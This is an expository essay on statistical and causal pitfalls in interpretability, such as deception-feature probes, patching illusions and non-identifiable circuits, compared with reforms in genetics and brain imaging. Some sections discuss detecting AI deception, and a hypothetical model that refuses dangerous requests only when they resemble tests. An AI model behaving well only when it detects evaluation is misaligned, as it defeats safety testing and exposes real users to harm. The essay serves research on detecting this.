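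Poldrack tested the common inference that activity in Broca's area means a person is using language. In a database of published results, this area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. Activity in Broca's area would therefore raise the probability of language use from 50% to only 69%, or from 10% to 20%.

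The result depends on how precisely researchers define the region. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack also cautions that the database sorted studies into broad categories such as "language", whereas researchers usually want to infer something more specific.

Some brain regions are active in so many tasks that their activity is little evidence of any particular one. If a region is active in 80% of tasks that require working memory and 60% of tasks that do not, the Bayes factor is 80/60, or 1.33. Seeing activity there would raise a 20% chance that a task involves working memory to only 25%. The inference would be weak even if every study of working memory found activity in the region. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that such studies show what is enough to activate a region, not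 what its activity means. They are more hopeful about inferences within a known context, such as what a certain pattern means when a person is reading.

### Does an active deception feature mean deception?

The same reasoning applies to the claim that a model must be deceiving someone because its "deception feature" is active. Researchers usually give a feature this name because it responds to texts about deception, so it may also be active when the model summarises a novel about a con man or explains how to recognise fraud.

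Consider 10,000 responses with the following invented numbers:

| Type of response | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 80 |
| Honest, about deception | 300 | 240 |
| Honest, about something else | 9,600 | 96 |

The feature is active in 416 responses, of which 80, or 19%, are deceptive. The Bayes factor is about 24, ten times the figure for Broca's area, but deception is so rare here that most of the responses that activate the feature are still honest. If researchers had tested the feature only on deceptive responses and on honest responses about subjects other than deception, they would have found that 80 of the 176 responses that activated it, or 45%, were deceptive. Researchers can therefore expose this error by surveying the feature's activity across many kinds of text, including honest discussions of deception.

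*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how hard the task is in practice. A probe for falsified information ranked deceptive cases above honest ones 97.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsified information, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at the 2% threshold, an honest run of 50 turns would trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time if false alarms were independent. The activations also came from a second model that processed transcripts of the first, so the probe detected signs of deception in the transcript, not the first model's intentions.

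Applying Bayes' rule also requires examples that researchers know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may simply have learned a reflex. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be playing a role, and a prompt can change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the scenario to see whether the behaviour follows the model's beliefs. For example, a model that still tells the same lie when the listener clearly knows the truth is less likely to be acting strategically.

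An inactive feature is evidence of honesty only if the feature has to be active whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues doubt that simpler kinds of deception share a single mechanism. A chess program can play a certain kind of attack often without any component that represents it, because it finds each attack through a separate search of possible moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour without a matching feature.

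### Information that the network does not use

Even if a probe is free of confounding and detects exactly the right property, the network may not use that property. Hu and colleagues recount that Ravichander and colleagues showed this for linguistic properties in 2021, and that Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much a property matters for the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

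The same information can be decoded from many directions in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly looked for directions that distinguished deceptive from honest responses, removing each one before searching for the next. They found 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. These directions probably don't all play a separate part in producing deception, and many could be by-products.

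The direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model behaves differently. If a team removes one of the hundred directions and nothing changes, the model may be using another. If the team removes all of them and the behaviour changes, the removal may have damaged the model in general, so the team also needs to remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

### When the intervention creates the effect

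Changing a component and observing the result provides stronger evidence than a correlation, but the change itself can mislead. Hu and colleagues give an example from birdsong. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers after an initial decline. The sudden loss disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals, so the first experiment makes the region seem more essential to singing than it is.

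Ablation can have the same effect on a network. If a neuron's activation normally ranges from 4 to 6, setting it to zero moves it five times as far from its average as real text ever does. Later components have never received such a signal, so their response is weak evidence of what the neuron normally does. Researchers can check by repeating the experiment with the neuron set to values it takes on real prompts. If the effect disappears, the unnatural value probably caused it.

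Real values are not a complete safeguard, because a patch can combine them in a way that never occurs naturally. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can work through a pathway that is normally dormant, as Lin and Liu recount in *Position* (2026). A small example shows how this happens. Let an activation consist of two numbers:

- The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". No later component uses it.
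- The second is always 0 on real text. Later components would favour "Mary" if it rose.

The activation is therefore (1, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John". Researchers suspect that the model stores the name along the diagonal, the direction that gives both numbers equal weight. An activation's position on the diagonal is the sum of the two numbers divided by √2, which is 0.71 for "Mary" and −0.71 for "John". To patch the "John" activation, they move it along the diagonal until its position is also 0.71:

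(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model switches to "Mary". The patch has succeeded, but the conclusion is wrong because the model never uses the first number, and the second contains no information about the name.

Researchers can detect the mistake by patching the two numbers separately. Changing the first from −1 to 1 has no effect because nothing uses it, and patching the second has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0. It is a warning sign if an effect appears only when researchers patch the combination, or if the patched activation never occurs on real text.

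In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that Makelov's definition of an illusion would also cover some explanations that seem correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its method. The objection is reasonable for real networks, where few directions are completely unused or dormant. But patching the parts separately is useful even if researchers disagree about the definition, because it shows how much each part contributes.

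### When other components compensate

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. The score falls by the component's own contribution minus whatever other components add to compensate. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.7 once it is gone, the score falls by only 0.3. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of compensation, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect, when they ablated the Name Mover Heads. Hu and colleagues note that its size varies between inputs, so a test on a few prompts may not reveal it.

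To measure the compensation, researchers can ablate the head while holding all later components at the values they had in the original run. The score then falls by the full 2.0, and the difference between the two results is the compensation. The 2.0 measures what the head does in the intact model, while removing the head would lower the score by only 0.3. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs the second kind of measurement, taken on many kinds of prompt.

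### Relevance, role and organization

Hu and colleagues distinguish between a component's causal relevance, its role and the organization of the mechanism it belongs to. A component is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs. The organization is how the components depend on one another. Each claim needs its own experiment, as in this invented example of an attention head involved in refusing harmful requests:

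| Claim | Experiment that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Relevance: the head affects refusals | Ablate it and compare the refusal rate with the rate after ablating other heads |
| Role: the head detects harmful requests | Check whether it is equally active when the model declines a harmless request for lack of information |
| Organization: the head causes refusals through a group of later heads | Block only the connections to those heads and see whether the refusals continue |

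If the head were just as active when the model declined harmless requests, it might only help to phrase the refusal. Ablating it could lower the refusal rate whether it detects harm or helps to phrase refusals, so the first experiment cannot show which it does.

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often skip these distinctions and treat a good score on faithfulness or a similar measure as proof of a causal claim. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it depends on and test at least one of them. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section listing such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a score instead. Lin and Liu selected these papers deliberately and only one person rated them, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. They also report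 that none of the 30 papers in a second audit had such a section, but the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find one.

Experiments can reveal how components are organized, as in a mouse study that Hu and colleagues describe. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neural activity on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. The two sides might work independently, hold the same plan as backups for each other, or depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown that its recovery depended on the other.

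## When several explanations fit equally well

In the mouse experiment, each side of the brain could maintain the movement plan without the other. Neural networks often have spare pathways too. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, two circuits that each contain only one of them can both be perfectly faithful.

This is an example of non-identifiability, where the available evidence cannot single out one explanation, however much data researchers collect. Averaging over more prompts can reduce noise, but it cannot distinguish between two circuits that both reproduce the network's answer on every possible prompt.

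### Two pathways to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a network that has only two internal components, A and B. The input X is either 0 or 1. Both components copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Suppose researchers test the faithfulness of every possible circuit by setting the components outside it to 0. The circuits {A} and {B} each give the right output for both inputs, because either component can carry the signal alone. The circuit {A, B} also gives the right output for both. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0.

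Researchers often break such ties by choosing the smallest circuit. In this example, that rule excludes {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leaves {A} and {B}. Since A and B are exactly alike, researchers can choose between them only by favoring one arbitrarily.

Setting one component directly does separate the circuits:

| Test | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
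| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When X is 0 and researchers set A to 1, the network's output changes to 1. Setting A to 1 here is ordinary activation patching, since 1 is the value A would have on the other input. The circuit {B} wrongly predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Only {A, B} matches the network in every row.

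The right test was easy to find because the network is so small. In a large network, a spare pathway may operate only on certain prompts, and researchers don't know in advance which patches will reveal it.

### Questions, explanations and errors

The same paper proposes that researchers state three choices whenever they explain a network: which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure the error in the answers. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only admissible one with the lowest error.

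A standard faithfulness test measures the difference between a circuit's output and the network's on ordinary inputs. The admissible explanations are the possible circuits, and the error is this difference. In the two-pathway example, three circuits have zero error. Only one still does when the test also covers the effects of setting A to 1 or B to 1.

When a network has several pathways that are each sufficient, the main remedy is to ask more questions about it. Probes usually need a different remedy because many classifiers can fit the same labelled activations. Researchers then have to narrow the explanations they allow, for example by considering only simple classifiers. If neither remedy singles out one explanation, the paper recommends reporting all those that fit. For the two-pathway network, researchers would report that either pathway is enough instead of naming one of them as the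 circuit.

The framework does not stop researchers from making choices that favour their own explanation. If a team considers only {A} and the empty circuit, {A} wins outright only because the team excluded the alternatives. The paper concedes this and asks researchers to disclose their choices so that readers can judge them.

### How geneticists report ambiguity

Geneticists have the same difficulty because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. A significant association in a GWAS therefore marks a region of the genome, and the variant with the strongest association may not be the one that affects the trait.

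Geneticists use fine-mapping to narrow the region down. They calculate the probability that each variant is the causal one, then report a credible set, the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

Suppose a region contains two variants, one of which affects the trait, and both were equally plausible at the start. The correlation between them is 0.95. If the association for the causal variant is 6 standard errors from zero, the association for its neighbour will typically be 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 standard errors from zero. The data then favour the causal variant by a factor of about

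e^((6² − 5.7²)/2) ≈ 5.8

This gives the causal variant a probability of 85%, so the credible set has to include both variants. With four times as many people, the two associations rise to 12 and 11.4 standard errors, the factor rises to about 1,100, and the credible set shrinks to the causal variant alone.

If the correlation is exactly 1, the two associations are always equal, so the probabilities stay at 50% each even if the study includes everyone in the population. Geneticists then need another kind of evidence. They can study a population in which people do not always inherit the two variants together, or edit one variant in living cells, much as circuit researchers can set A without changing B.

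A credible set can still omit the causal variant, because the calculation assumes that this variant is among those the geneticists considered. A comparison of circuits similarly assumes that at least one of the candidates is a good explanation.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

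The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, they then looked for every way to assign logical steps to the neurons that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

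They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, at 159 places in the network in total.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit that fits perfectly may still do so after a useless connection is added, and the two versions then count as separate explanations. The same algorithm in different neurons also counts as a separate explanation. But these duplicates cannot explain why two different algorithms both fitted.

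As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. But the number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for each. Language models are far larger than these networks and also learn far more tasks, so the toy results cannot show how ambiguous the circuits in language models are.

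*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in real language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A single reported circuit may therefore be most misleading on the prompts where a model's behaviour is hardest to predict.

### When a random network passes the test

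The test that both XOR algorithms passed comes from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate step. For IOI, the step might be checking whether the names appear in the order "John, Mary, John" or "John, Mary, Mary". They then look for the part of the activations that holds this information, copy its value from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer.

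The information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it, which makes the test meaningless. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all information about the input and that suitable activations can produce any output.

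Their experiments went further than the theorem, using a flexible map to reach 100% accuracy on IOI in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A random network's activations still contain the sentence in scrambled form. A flexible map can extract the order of the names and then choose activations that happen to produce the required answer, so the result is attributed to the network even though the map solves the task.

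However, the map did badly on test sentences with names it had not been trained on, a problem that an ordinary split into training and test sentences had not revealed. Simpler maps were more informative. The accuracy of linear maps, which can only rotate the coordinates, roughly followed the network's own performance as it learned the task.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to store one of an algorithm's variables in a non-linear form, although smaller networks do. The lack of known cases in large models is an argument for allowing only linear maps.

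But linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider the false claim that a model uses the gender of a noun to choose between "is" and "are". A model's activations may contain one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that controls the verb. A linear map can combine them into a single direction, so that patching in a value from a sentence about a woman changes "is" to "are", even though the model never connects gender to the verb. They found such "parasite features" in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

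The mistake resembles the one Makelov and colleagues described, in which a patch activates a dormant pathway. Here the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, so a search for dormant pathways would not reveal the mistake, but patching the two directions separately could.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether different circuits for the same task do the same thing. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They searched for a circuit three times for each model in each condition, for a total of 75.

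Circuits from different word-frequency bands looked different, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37 in the largest model. But two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts, not from word frequency.

The differences between the circuits had little effect on performance. Connections that the search selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on that one. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

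Circuits can perform well across conditions without sharing a mechanism. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} would both work on every input, yet they have no connections in common. The connections shared among the 75 circuits are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Removing each of the 75 circuits also reduced the model's accuracy to less than half a percent, whereas the two-pathway network would still work through B if A were removed. The 75 circuits are therefore more likely to be variants of one mechanism than separate backups.

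Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small networks on two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, with the prompt's first token determining which rule applied. In six of these networks, ablations had already shown that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This was a fairly easy test, because one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLPs, so the method might still miss a subtler difference.

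The scoring method also affects how good a circuit looks. Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, while many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under the stricter method and 85 percentage points more under the looser one, which let information through connections that were not in the circuit.

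Describing circuits in terms of whole components can make them more consistent but less specific to a task. In five models from three families, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that component-level circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but that circuits for unrelated tasks contained largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

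### Circuits that succeed on different prompts

The other study is the August 2026 test of 15,840 settings on IOI. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, checked whether the resulting circuits answered the same prompts correctly. Two circuits agreed, both being right or both wrong, about 60% of the time. Some agreement is due to luck. If two unrelated circuits are each right on 70% of prompts, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

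kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

One reason to doubt that conclusion is that many of the circuits barely worked. The smallest circuits, about a third of the total, were about 51% accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Circuits that are right only by chance will succeed on different prompts.

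The search methods may be partly responsible. Mahale used fast approximations, while Makou and colleagues used a slower method that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect. Makou and colleagues also tried a fast approximation. In the four larger models, the circuits it found recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by the slower method recovered 79–99%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with IOI in GPT-2. It tested circuits that one fast method had found for four sentence patterns. On the patterns used to find them, the circuits had faithfulness scores between −0.52 and 0.12, where 1 would be a full match.

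Mahale also varied many things besides the prompts. Some pairs of circuits came from different kinds of ablation, which can produce different results even for the same set of connections. The random seed determined which prompts the study sampled, and prompt-by-prompt agreement is meaningful only if both circuits were tested on the same prompts. Comparing answers to different prompts would push kappa towards zero, whatever the mechanisms.

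Weak circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But kappa is a poor guide to mechanisms when accuracy is high. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. The errors might come from the artificial values that replace the rest of the network, not from a difference in how the circuits work.

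The same calculation weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. So those circuits may not make the same mistakes either, and the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

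Makou and colleagues have the stronger evidence about mechanisms, at least for simple copying and for subject-verb agreement, where a smaller repeat gave similar results. Mahale's result is a good reason not to assume any two published circuits are equivalent, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many ways to do IOI. A better test would run only the Mahale circuits that closely match the full model, using the same new prompts and the same ablation, and check whether the connections they share are enough for the task.

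### A dispute about shuffling

Sometimes two explanations compete because each is incomplete. Researchers have trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the possible shuffles of five cards. One shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that matches their combined effect.

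Two peer-reviewed papers explain such networks differently. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks instead track which of certain sets an element belongs to, such as the set of all shuffles that move the top card to third place.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then developed a third account that reconciled the two. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe both earlier explanations as partly correct but hard to compare because the teams had used different methods.

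The two ideas are related. One way to write a shuffle as a matrix is to put a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the top card moves to third place, and a 0 there otherwise. That entry shows whether the shuffle belongs to the set in the example, so evidence for sets does not necessarily count against matrices.

Wu and colleagues also tested their account with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. An explanation that leaves out an important part of the computation will give a weak guarantee. This test is more demanding than checking whether an explanation fits the experiments so far, and it lets researchers compare explanations on a common scale. Such proofs are much harder to produce for a large language model.

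### When ambiguity matters for safety

Ambiguity is harmless if every explanation that fits leads to the same decision. A geneticist can predict a person's risk of disease from a neighbouring variant almost as well as from the causal one, if people in that population inherit the two together. But a company that wants to develop a drug has to know which gene is responsible.

Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic view of interpretability, in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network. This standard is reasonable for a steering method that a developer has tested thoroughly on the kinds of prompt it will face. The developer can measure how well the method works without knowing which of several circuits is correct.

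A faithful explanation is not enough to support a claim that removing a component makes a model safe. Suppose an output of 1 in the two-pathway network means the model helps with a dangerous request. A developer who reports {A} as the circuit has a perfectly faithful explanation, but deleting A changes nothing because B still produces the same output. Monitoring A could also fail. If B also responded to requests in another language and A did not, the monitor would miss all the requests in that language.

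The most serious case is a claim that a model will behave as well in use as it did in testing. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in its safety tests. It may refuse any dangerous request, or only those that look like part of a test. Both explanations fit every result, and more tests of the same kind will not show which is right. But if the second is right, the model will stop refusing dangerous requests once people are using it and the requests no longer look like tests.

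The developer needs requests for which the two explanations predict different behavior, such as dangerous requests with no sign of a test. If researchers can find the activations that distinguish tests from ordinary use, they can also patch those activations during a test with values from ordinary use and see whether the model still refuses. If the refusals stop, and a random patch of the same size does not stop them, the model is probably unsafe. If the refusals continue, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers found the right activations and no other pathway carries the same information.

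## Publication, incentives and how the two older fields reformed

Even if every team analysed its data flawlessly, the published literature could still mislead, because researchers and journals publish significant results more often than non-significant ones. This is called publication bias. If 20 teams test a gene that has no effect, on average one will get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers will see one positive study and no negative ones.

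Dick, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) concede in *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* that the preference for positive results is understandable. A study can fail to support a hypothesis for many uninteresting reasons, such as too few participants or a poor questionnaire, while a positive result seems to teach us something. But a false positive can misdirect years of research and funding.

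### New findings and attempts to repeat them

Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed the 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested whether a particular gene and a particular environment interact in psychiatric disorders. Of the studies that tested an interaction for the first time, 96% found a significant result, compared with 27% of the replication attempts, according to Medical Xpress' *Improvements are needed for accuracy in gene-by-environment interaction studies* (2011).

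Duncan and Keller blamed publication bias for much of this gap, but it would have to be extreme to produce the gap alone. Suppose 1,000 teams look for new interactions and 270 get a significant result, the same rate as the replication teams. For those 270 to make up 96% of published studies, only 11 of the other 730 teams could publish, or about one in 65. Flexible analysis probably contributed too. If it raised the number of significant results from 270 to 600, the same 96% would require 25 of the other 400 teams to publish, or one in 16.

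Spielmans points out in *Genes Plus Environment in Psychiatry* that larger replication studies were also less likely to succeed than smaller ones. If the interactions were real, the larger studies should have succeeded more often, because they had more power. Publication bias would explain the pattern. A team can easily dismiss a small null result as inconclusive and leave it unpublished, but is more likely to publish a large study whatever its result. The 27% is therefore probably too high as well.

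It also matters how closely a study has to follow the original to count as a replication. A direct replication tests the same variant, environment and outcome with the same statistical model, while an indirect one changes at least one of these. Dick and colleagues report that researchers trying to repeat Caspi's finding on stress and depression counted stress over periods from one month to a lifetime. They cite a review in which only 5 of 18 studies reported how well their measure of stress worked. Indirect replications can add support for a hypothesis but rarely take it away, because a success seems to extend the original finding, while defenders can say that a failed study was too different to count.

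### Why a good mechanism outlives the finding

Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) recounts how researchers soon moved from replicating the link between a variant of the serotonin transporter gene and depression to explaining it. Seven studies reported that the variant affected activity in the amygdala. One reported that it changed how the amygdala processed ambiguous facial expressions, and another that it altered the amygdala's connections with a region involved in attention.

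Findings like these make a hypothesis seem better established, but their relevance depends on the link with depression, which they don't test. Even if the variant affects the amygdala, it might not noticeably change anyone's risk of depression. Because the new studies measured something different, a failure to replicate the original link did not directly contradict them.

Simple stories about genes and environment were also popular. According to The Hastings Center's *A Decade’s Worth of Gene-Environment Interaction Studies, in Hindsight*, two papers by Caspi, Moffitt and their colleagues had more than 7,000 citations by 2014, compared with about 9,500 for Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA. The essay describes a later article in which Duncan and two co-authors argued that researchers should have been sceptical from the start. By the early 2000s it was clear that about 95% of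 positive results for single candidate genes were false, yet researchers chose the same kinds of genes for their interaction studies.

Corrections came slowly. *Science* published Caspi's depression paper in 2003. A meta-analysis that found no interaction appeared in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, but not until 2009. The large test of 18 candidate genes followed in 2019.

Meanwhile the supporting literature kept growing. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?*, a review of 315 papers from 2002 to early 2015, reports that about 67–83% of studies found significant interactions, whatever type of environment they examined. About 70% of the papers used samples that other papers also used. If a sample shows an unusual pattern by chance, ten papers about it may all show traces of it, so they provide much less evidence than ten papers about different people.

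### Journal policies and consortia in genetics

In 2011 the journal *Behavior Genetics* stopped accepting most candidate-gene papers that reported a new finding without replicating it. Its editor explained the policy in Hewitt (2011), *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*. A paper now usually had to be one of the following:

- a direct replication with adequate power, whether the result was positive or negative
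- a new finding together with a direct replication in the same paper
- a new finding that passed the genome-wide threshold after correction for every trait, gene, environment and subgroup tested
- a meta-analysis of studies of the same variant and the same outcome

The *Journal of Abnormal Child Psychology* adopted a similar policy two years later. In *Editorial Policy for Candidate Gene Studies*, Johnston, Lahey and Matthys (2013) promised to give successful and failed replications equal priority. They also told researchers to base a replication's sample size on the lower end of the original estimate's confidence interval, because the estimate itself is often inflated. They acknowledged that strict rules would keep some true discoveries out of the journal.

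These policies did not end the practice, because researchers could publish elsewhere. Grabitz and colleagues reviewed 30 genetic studies from leading neuroscience journals and found that only nine included a replication sample or set out to repeat an earlier finding. As late as 2023, *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse* (Jiang, Chen and Chen) reviewed 44 studies, 38 of which reported positive findings. An expert panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health went further than the journals, recommending that candidate-gene studies of behaviour and mental illness "should be abandoned in favor of well-powered, unbiased association studies", according to *Major Depressive Disorder*.

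Few laboratories could recruit enough people for such studies, so geneticists formed consortia to pool their samples. In 2013 one of these, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, analysed 9,240 people with depression and found no variant that passed the genome-wide threshold. A 2019 analysis that included 246,363 people with depression found 102 variants that did. In 2025 the consortium reported 697 associations at 635 places in the genome, or loci, from 688,808 people with depression and more than four million without it.

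### Thresholds, replication and shared results

Larger samples would have helped geneticists much less if they had kept the old significance threshold. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* gives an example from chronic fatigue syndrome research. Researchers tested nine variants of one gene in 40 patients and 42 controls, and four were significant at 0.05. None of the four would have passed a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, and none replicated in UK Biobank, where the smallest p-value was 0.71.

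Requiring a replication in the same paper changed how researchers presented new findings. The team behind the Dunedin study, the long-term study of New Zealanders that Caspi used, published its early findings on genes, maltreatment and stress without a replication. Five years later, the team reported that a single gene might influence how breastfeeding affects IQ and included a successful replication in a group of British children, according to *Epidemiology of child psychopathology*.

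One replication is not enough to establish a very unlikely hypothesis. If the odds that a variant matters start at 1 to 1,000, an original result and a replication that are both significant at the 0.05 threshold, with 80% power, raise the probability that it matters to only about 20%.

The choice of replication sample also matters. Johnston and colleagues considered a random split of one large sample a particularly strong test because both halves use the same methods. This is right if the concern is that a result arose by chance. However, Hewitt warned that researchers can replicate an artefact, and a random split allows this because both halves share any confounding by ancestry. Two halves of a set of prompts likewise share the peculiarities of their template.

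Geneticists also began to share summary statistics, which give the estimated effect of each variant and its uncertainty but no individual's data. Other teams can then pool the results or check a variant without recruiting new participants. Sharing results for every variant reduces selective reporting, because it includes the variants that showed no clear association.

The best evidence that the reforms worked is that the new findings replicate. Of the 102 variants from the 2019 depression analysis, 87 (85%) were significant after correction for multiple tests in a separate sample of 1.3 million people. Comparing this with the 27% for gene-environment studies is not entirely fair, because those replication studies had far fewer participants, although large samples were one of the reforms. It is hard to say how much each reform contributed, since the same studies usually had large samples,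 strict thresholds and a replication.

The new approach also confirmed a few of the old candidate genes. Dick and colleagues mention genes for the enzymes that break down alcohol, which affect alcohol dependence, and a group of nicotine receptor genes, for which several GWAS found p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰. They describe these as rare exceptions.

### Slower changes in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers adopted many of the same ideas, but more gradually. In 2017 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping published guidelines on what an imaging paper should report, including every step of the analysis. Public repositories such as OpenNeuro and NeuroVault made it easier to share scans and unthresholded maps. Reporting guidelines help readers see which choices a team made, but they do not prevent the team from choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

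Registered reports address both this problem and publication bias. Researchers submit their hypothesis and methods to a journal before they collect the data. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. With ordinary preregistration, a journal can still reject a null result, or the researchers may never submit it.

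The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013. The clearest evidence of their effect comes from psychology, where Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in 2021. Of the registered reports, 44% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or for replications, but a difference this large is hard to explain without publication bias or flexible analysis.

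Large cohorts have probably changed brain imaging more than any other reform. To show how unreliable small studies are, Marek and colleagues needed scans of tens of thousands of people, which other researchers had already collected and shared. Liu, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2023) used 37,447 scans from UK Biobank to estimate how many people a study needs to find replicable associations between the brain and various traits. About 300 may be enough for age, but studies of the other traits they tested, such as intelligence and neuroticism, needed at least 1,000.

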